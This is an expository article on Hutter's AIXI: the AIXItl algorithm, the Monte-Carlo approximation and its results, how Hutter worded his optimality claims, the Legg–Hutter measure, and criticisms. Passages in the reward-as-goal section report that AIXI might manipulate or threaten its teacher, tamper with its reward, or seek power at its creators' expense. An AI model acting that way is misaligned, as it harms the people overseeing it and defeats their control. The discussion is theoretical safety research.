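Hutter's substitute for AIXI had to run on an ordinary computer. He first considered keeping the AIXI formula and restricting ξ to programs of at most l bits that answer within t steps. But this agent would be guaranteed to match only rivals that plan by the same exhaustive search. In chess, such a rival examines every line of play within its time limit and, Hutter notes, plays very poorly.

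AIXItl therefore searches through policies instead of environments. In each cycle, a candidate policy outputs an action and a rating, meant to be a lower bound on the reward the policy can expect under ξ from then on. A bad policy could output an enormous rating, so Hutter admits only policies with a formal proof that their rating never exceeds their expected reward, whatever the history. Such proofs exist even though the expected reward can't be computed, because a computer can approximate it from below. If a policy stops this calculation early and outputs the total so far, its rating can't be too high.

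The designer chooses l, t and a proof length l_P. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Write down every string of l_P bits, find the ones that prove some policy's ratings valid, and keep those policies.
2. Discard every policy longer than l bits.
3. Whenever one of the remaining policies takes more than t steps in a cycle, stop it and set its rating for that cycle to 0.
4. In each cycle, run all the policies on the actual history, including those that would have acted differently earlier.
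5. Take the action of the policy with the highest rating, receive the observation and reward, and return to step 4.

Hutter's theorem compares AIXItl with any policy that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle and has a validity proof of at most l_P bits. In every cycle and after every history, AIXItl's rating is at least as high as that policy's. This follows from step 5. Hutter calls AIXItl "effectively more intelligent" than these policies, a phrase he defines by comparing ratings, not rewards. Suppose policy A has an expected reward of 12 but a rating of only 3, while policy B has an expected reward of 5 and a rating of 5. AIXItl follows B, which is consistent with the theorem even though A has the higher expected reward.

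AIXItl is computable in principle but too slow to run in practice. The algorithm is short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of l · t · l_P, but each cycle takes about t · 2^l steps. With l = 100 bits, which is about a dozen characters of text, the factor 2^l is about 1.3 × 10^30. If each policy needed one second per cycle, running them all in turn would take about 4 × 10^22 years for a single action. The set-up in step 1 runs only once, but according to Hutter's 2003 article it takes time on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P). A proof about a program is normally much longer than the program, so the set-up usually takes far longer than all the cycles anyone would run. For proofs of 1,000 bits, it would take about 10^307 steps.

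Hutter lists several limits besides the computation required. A policy may, like policy A, find good actions quickly but need far too long to justify them with a high rating. He doubts that sophisticated policies can entirely separate finding an action from justifying it, but concedes that the justification might not translate into a good estimate of reward. Other policies may have valid ratings but no proof that they are valid, or only a proof longer than l_P.

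AIXItl can also switch policies in every cycle, so each policy must be able to continue plans that others began. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, which is usually difficult, though changing players between games is easy. He expected AIXItl's behavior to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as l, t and l_P grow. Hutter's December 2000 report lists this convergence among the algorithm's properties, but the 2003 article again states it only as an expectation.

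### The Monte-Carlo approximation

Hutter thought that AIXItl could run in toy environments at best. Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues described the first practical agent built directly on AIXI in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009; journal version 2011). The agent does not try to search through all programs.

The agent replaces ξ with a mixture of simple statistical models in which the probability of the next bit depends only on a limited number of preceding bits (32 to 96 in the tests). Smaller models get more weight, as in ξ. Context Tree Weighting, an existing method, calculates this mixture exactly and quickly. The agent replaces full expectimax with Monte-Carlo tree search, a technique known from computer Go that samples possible futures at random and concentrates on the promising ones. In the tests, the agent looked 2 to 12 cycles ahead.

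Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems whose rules it had to learn. In Tiger, for example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. The agent loses 1 point each time it listens, which gives the right location 85% of the time, and loses 100 points if it opens the wrong door. In Extended Tiger, the agent must also stand up before it can open a door, but it can hear the tiger only while sitting. In the table, "one-step search" is a simpler planner that samples futures without building a search tree.

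| Task | Cycles of experience | Seconds per action | Reward per cycle | Reward with one-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe (random opponent) | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
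| Rock-paper-scissors (biased opponent) | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

These results are optimal or close to it. In Kuhn poker, for instance, the best possible average against that opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent also matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task those algorithms could run. The experiments ran on a single eight-core workstation. But planning several steps ahead made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest set of tasks, where an accurate model matters more than deep planning.

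The hardest test was a version of Pacman with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill. Nobody knows the best possible score, so the result shows that the agent improved with experience but not how close it came to the optimum.

The agent lacked two features that distinguish AIXI. It could model only patterns that show up in recent bits, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. It also needed a separate rule for exploration, because AIXI's exploration comes from planning ahead, and planning far enough ahead was computationally intractable. During learning, the agent initially acted at random in at least 90% of cycles, and that share was gradually reduced.

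### Later work

Approximating AIXI in practice remains "a key area of interest", according to *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025). Theorists have also kept changing the ideal agent, as Kim and Lee did with AIQI.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) connects AIXI with large neural networks. It describes training a very large network to predict internet-scale data as a resource-bounded approximation of universal prediction that improves with scale. Following the AIXI recipe would then mean adding explicit search and planning on top of the predictor. The paper treats this connection as some support for the conjecture that current training methods can go quite far toward general intelligence. But the connection is an analogy with AIXI's design, so AIXI's theorems do not carry over to such systems. Putnam's argument applies to trained networks,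 as it does to all computable predictors.

*From AGI to ASI* also points out that AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world in which it acts. AIXI considers only computable environments, and a world containing AIXI is not one of them because AIXI is incomputable. No approximation of ξ removes this limitation from the original theory.

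## How the claim was worded and received

Hutter has called AIXI optimal since 2000, but he has meant different things by it in different texts. In the abstract of the April 2000 report, he wrote of "strong arguments" that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", where "unbiased" means that its design does not depend on the true environment. He was more careful in the introduction, where he called AIXI the best system "in a sense to be clarified" and admitted that it was difficult to prove that it is optimal and in what sense.

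In December, Hutter (2000) made a stronger claim in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, that AIXI behaves optimally in any computable environment, and gave poker, auctions and car driving as examples. Taken literally, this conflicts with his Heaven and Hell example from April, in which no agent without prior knowledge can do well in both environments. "Optimally" therefore can't mean "as well as an agent that knows the environment". In both papers, his main claim is only that he expects no other program to learn significantly faster.

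Hutter also wrote in both papers that AIXI "formally" solves the AI problem. He explained in a footnote that a formal solution is a rigorous definition that uniquely specifies the answer. In this sense, anyone who defines perfect play has formally solved chess, even if they can't find a good move. Hutter also considered making AIXItl practical by replacing its exhaustive search with genetic algorithms or better theorem provers, but this seemed to him to move the AI problem to a different level, which "presents, in no way, a solution". He still thought it an achievement to have reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions", since the other general systems he knew of either needed further assumptions about the environment or were not clearly universal and optimal.

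On the web page for his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter suggests AIXI as a mathematical definition of AI, a problem he thought nobody had yet defined well. He also treats the claim that no general-purpose agent is more intelligent than AIXI as provable, though only at more than book length. On the same page, he offers 100 to 500 euros for value bounds or related optimality properties of AIXI, and calls this one of the core open questions.

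In the 2012 retrospective, Hutter put the word "solution" in quotation marks and described AIXI as more a formal definition than an algorithm. He listed Pareto optimality as proved, along with self-optimization for "a variant" of AIXI, but wrote only that AIXI would "likely" learn better than any other unbiased agent. He did not make this distinction in his 2016 slides, *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents*, where he stated as a "Claim" that AIXI is the most intelligent, "universally optimal" agent possible and cited the 2005 book under "Proof". A year earlier, he and Leike had shown that every policy is Pareto optimal.

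### Early readers

Christoph F. Strnadl reviewed *Universal Artificial Intelligence* on 27 April 2005. As far as Strnadl could check the argument, Hutter had succeeded and the case was "closed from a mathematician's point of view", but not for anyone who wanted to write the software. Strnadl noted that "optimal" refers to Hutter's own ranking of agents, which Hutter "argues and believes" to be reasonable. The mathematical case was therefore closed only for readers who accepted that ranking.

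In *Optimal Agents*, slides dated 27 September 2005, Hay (2005) described efforts such as AIXI as "the first steps not a complete solution". Hay agreed with Hutter that AI lacked a rigorous definition and that the first task was to solve AI with unlimited computing power, but objected to reward as the goal.

In 2008, Legg reported that few academics knew of AIXI. People working toward artificial general intelligence were more interested in it, though some were confused about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others discussed it on mailing lists and on the forum LessWrong.

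Summaries of the theorems tend to omit their conditions. In the abstract of his thesis, Legg credits Hutter with proving that universal agents converge to optimal behavior wherever a general agent can. That theorem applies to a separate Bayes policy for each class of environments, not to AIXI itself. Encyclopedia and popular accounts go further and call AIXI "proven optimal", or self-optimizing in every class where some policy is. A reader would conclude that AIXI eventually plays any set of slot machines optimally, which is false for some choices of reference machine.

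### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turned the theory of AIXI into a definition of intelligence. They began with an informal one, based on a survey of what psychologists and AI researchers had proposed: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version gives each policy π a score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}$$

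Here V is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ, and the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed bound.

Legg illustrates the measure with a playground slide. An agent at the bottom in cycle k can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for a reward of 0. An agent at the top in cycle k always slides down, for a reward of 2^(−k). An agent that considers only the next reward rests forever and collects 1/16 in total. One that looks two cycles ahead keeps climbing and sliding, and collects 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3. The second agent scores higher in this environment, as one would want.

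AIXI has the highest possible score "by construction", in Legg's words, because the score is the same weighted average that AIXI maximizes. Legg concludes that AIXI's score is an upper bound on the intelligence of all future machines, whatever their hardware. The mathematics is sound if AIXI and the score use the same reference machine. But the result doesn't show that AIXI is intelligent unless the score measures intelligence, and Legg arrived at the score by assuming that AIXI is optimally intelligent and working backwards to a measure. The score therefore can't count as independent evidence for AIXI. Support for the score has to come from the informal definition and from sensible rankings of simple agents, as in the slide example.

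Legg also suspects that humans might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, because the brain is specialized for certain kinds of information. Some people would reject the measure for this reason. Legg replies that AI researchers want something more general than human intelligence, and compares the critics to Simon Newcomb, an astronomer who accepted that airplanes moved through the air but refused to call it flying.

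Someone who accepts that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible has to grant that intelligence is the maximization of reward, that the environment is computable, that simpler environments deserve more weight, and that the amount of computation required doesn't matter.

### Reward as the goal

On the page for *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter argues that most if not all known facets of intelligence amount to pursuing a goal, so it is enough to study goal-driven systems. In AIXI, the agent receives its goal as a numerical reward.

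Hay was willing to model intelligence as the pursuit of a goal, but not to make reward the goal. People who build a robot to find lost pets want the pets found and don't care about the robot's total reward. By that standard, even AIμ, which knows its environment perfectly, isn't optimal. Maximizing reward produces the intended result only if something reliably links the reward to that result, such as a person who hands out the reward. If the link is imperfect, the agent may get the reward without producing the result.

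Hutter's remarks partly support Hay. In 2012, Hutter thought that AIXI would probably not tamper with its reward system, since doing so would be like taking drugs and would lead to an early death with little long-term reward. But he also listed manipulating or threatening the teacher as something AIXI might do to get more reward. Legg answers a different objection, that an intelligent agent must choose its own goals. He replies that we want to choose a machine's goal ourselves, and that human ambitions may also serve fixed biological drives. Hay also wanted designers to choose the goal, but doubted that reward would convey it.

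Wyeth and Hutter conceded in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, no matter what rewards those creators chose. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a value to every possible history of actions and observations. Hay's pet-finding robot fits this scheme if its designer can specify, for each history, the probability that the robot found the pet.

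The change raises a new problem, because some programs in ξ stop producing output and the agent has to value histories that break off. One option is to treat the break as the agent's death. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction. If the reward in cycle t is weighted by 2^(−t), always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. The other is to treat the rest of the history as unknown. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function, meaning one whose value can be estimated as closely as we like from a long enough beginning of the history. They still say that objective guarantees of optimality are difficult to prove. Their result also doesn't determine which utility function a designer should write down, and Hay had pointed out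 in 2005 that we don't know what we want well enough to program it.

### A computable world with the agent outside it

Roger Penrose argued that the brain depends on physics that no computer can simulate. In April 2000, Hutter called the argument "clever and nearly convincing" but thought it had loopholes. He believed the part of the world that matters to humans is mainly computable. Legg adds that standard physics contains no incomputable law. Even if someone discovered one, an agent built for computable worlds would probably still do well, because computable models describe our world accurately.

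Another possibility, which Hutter considered "more serious", is that evolution, which has had enormous computing power, may have stored something like Gregory Chaitin's number Ω in our genes. The first n binary digits of Ω encode the answers to 2^n undecidable problems. A short program might then take far too long to reach human intelligence, and a simple formal definition of AI would leave out the important part. Hutter did not rebut this objection.

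Another difficulty is that AIXI cannot represent itself as part of its world. In November 2025, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google wrote *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with Hutter. The paper replaces AIXI's candidate environments with "universes" that include the agent. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

The difference matters in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where two identical AI agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the rest of the world defects, but an embedded agent can cooperate because it takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose.

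Like Kim and Lee's agent, the new one relies on a reflective oracle, so it can model itself but still isn't computable. It takes the action that would be the best news about the world, as evidential decision theory recommends. The more orthodox causal decision theory compares actions only by what they cause, and recommends defection. Which agent acts optimally therefore depends on the decision theory as well as the prior.

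### More weight for simple environments

Wolpert and Macready's "No Free Lunch" theorem shows that no method outperforms any other when averaged evenly over all problems. Edmonds argued in 2006 that this makes a universal definition of intelligence impossible. Legg replied that the theorem doesn't apply because the Legg–Hutter measure gives simple environments more weight. The reply is correct, but AIXI's advantage therefore depends on the weights.

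*From AGI to ASI* acknowledges the objection that an average over all computable worlds may not be what matters for systems that have to work in ours. The paper answers that using a smaller class of worlds would require strong additional assumptions. It also accepts that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. Legg reports Peter Dayan's suggestion to let an agent keep its memory from one test environment to the next, so that an intelligent agent could adapt to the reference machine used in the test.

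In April 2000, Hutter proposed giving AIXI any available knowledge as its first observation. The bound on prediction errors is then ½ ln 2 · K, apart from a constant, where K is the number of further bits needed to describe the environment. If a manual reduces K from 1,000,000 to 1,000, the bound falls from about 347,000 to 347. The added knowledge helps with prediction but does not guarantee that AIXI will explore.

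### Setting aside the cost of computing

Hutter argues on the page for *Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AI remains a hard problem even with unlimited computing power. Perfect chess would become trivial, but driving a car would not, because nobody has defined exactly what the task is. He therefore wanted to define the problem first and deal with limits on computing power later.

The AI researcher Pei Wang holds that intelligence means working with limited resources. By that definition, AIXI falls outside the scale of intelligence rather than at the top of it, because it never has to decide what is worth computing. Legg takes the opposite view in his reply to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. Legg doesn't care whether a machine is clever or "absurdly inefficient", provided it succeeds in a wide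 range of environments. He and Wang disagree about what "intelligence" means, and no theorem about AIXI can settle that.

A definition that ignores computing limits could still be useful if it led to a practical design, and Hutter hoped to see specialized models derived from AIXI. But he agreed that practical systems would need special-purpose methods from the start. Legg showed that a computable predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be complex. He also proved that very powerful predictors exist but that mathematicians cannot discover them, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. AIXI's one-line formula is therefore no reason to expect a short program that is nearly as general.

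### AIXI as an upper bound

The most prominent recent use of AIXI as a standard is in *From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026. Its fourteen authors include Hutter, Legg, Orseau and Wyeth, so it is hardly an outside endorsement. The paper places AI systems on a continuum of intelligence, from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI at the far end. It describes superintelligence as outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

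The paper is more exact about optimality than Hutter was in December 2000. According to the paper, no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over environments using the universal prior, but AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment.

A large neural network may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI must eventually outperform it as the tests become more general, if both have seen the same training data. The paper grants that modern AI owes little of its progress to the theory. It compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a modern combustion engine.
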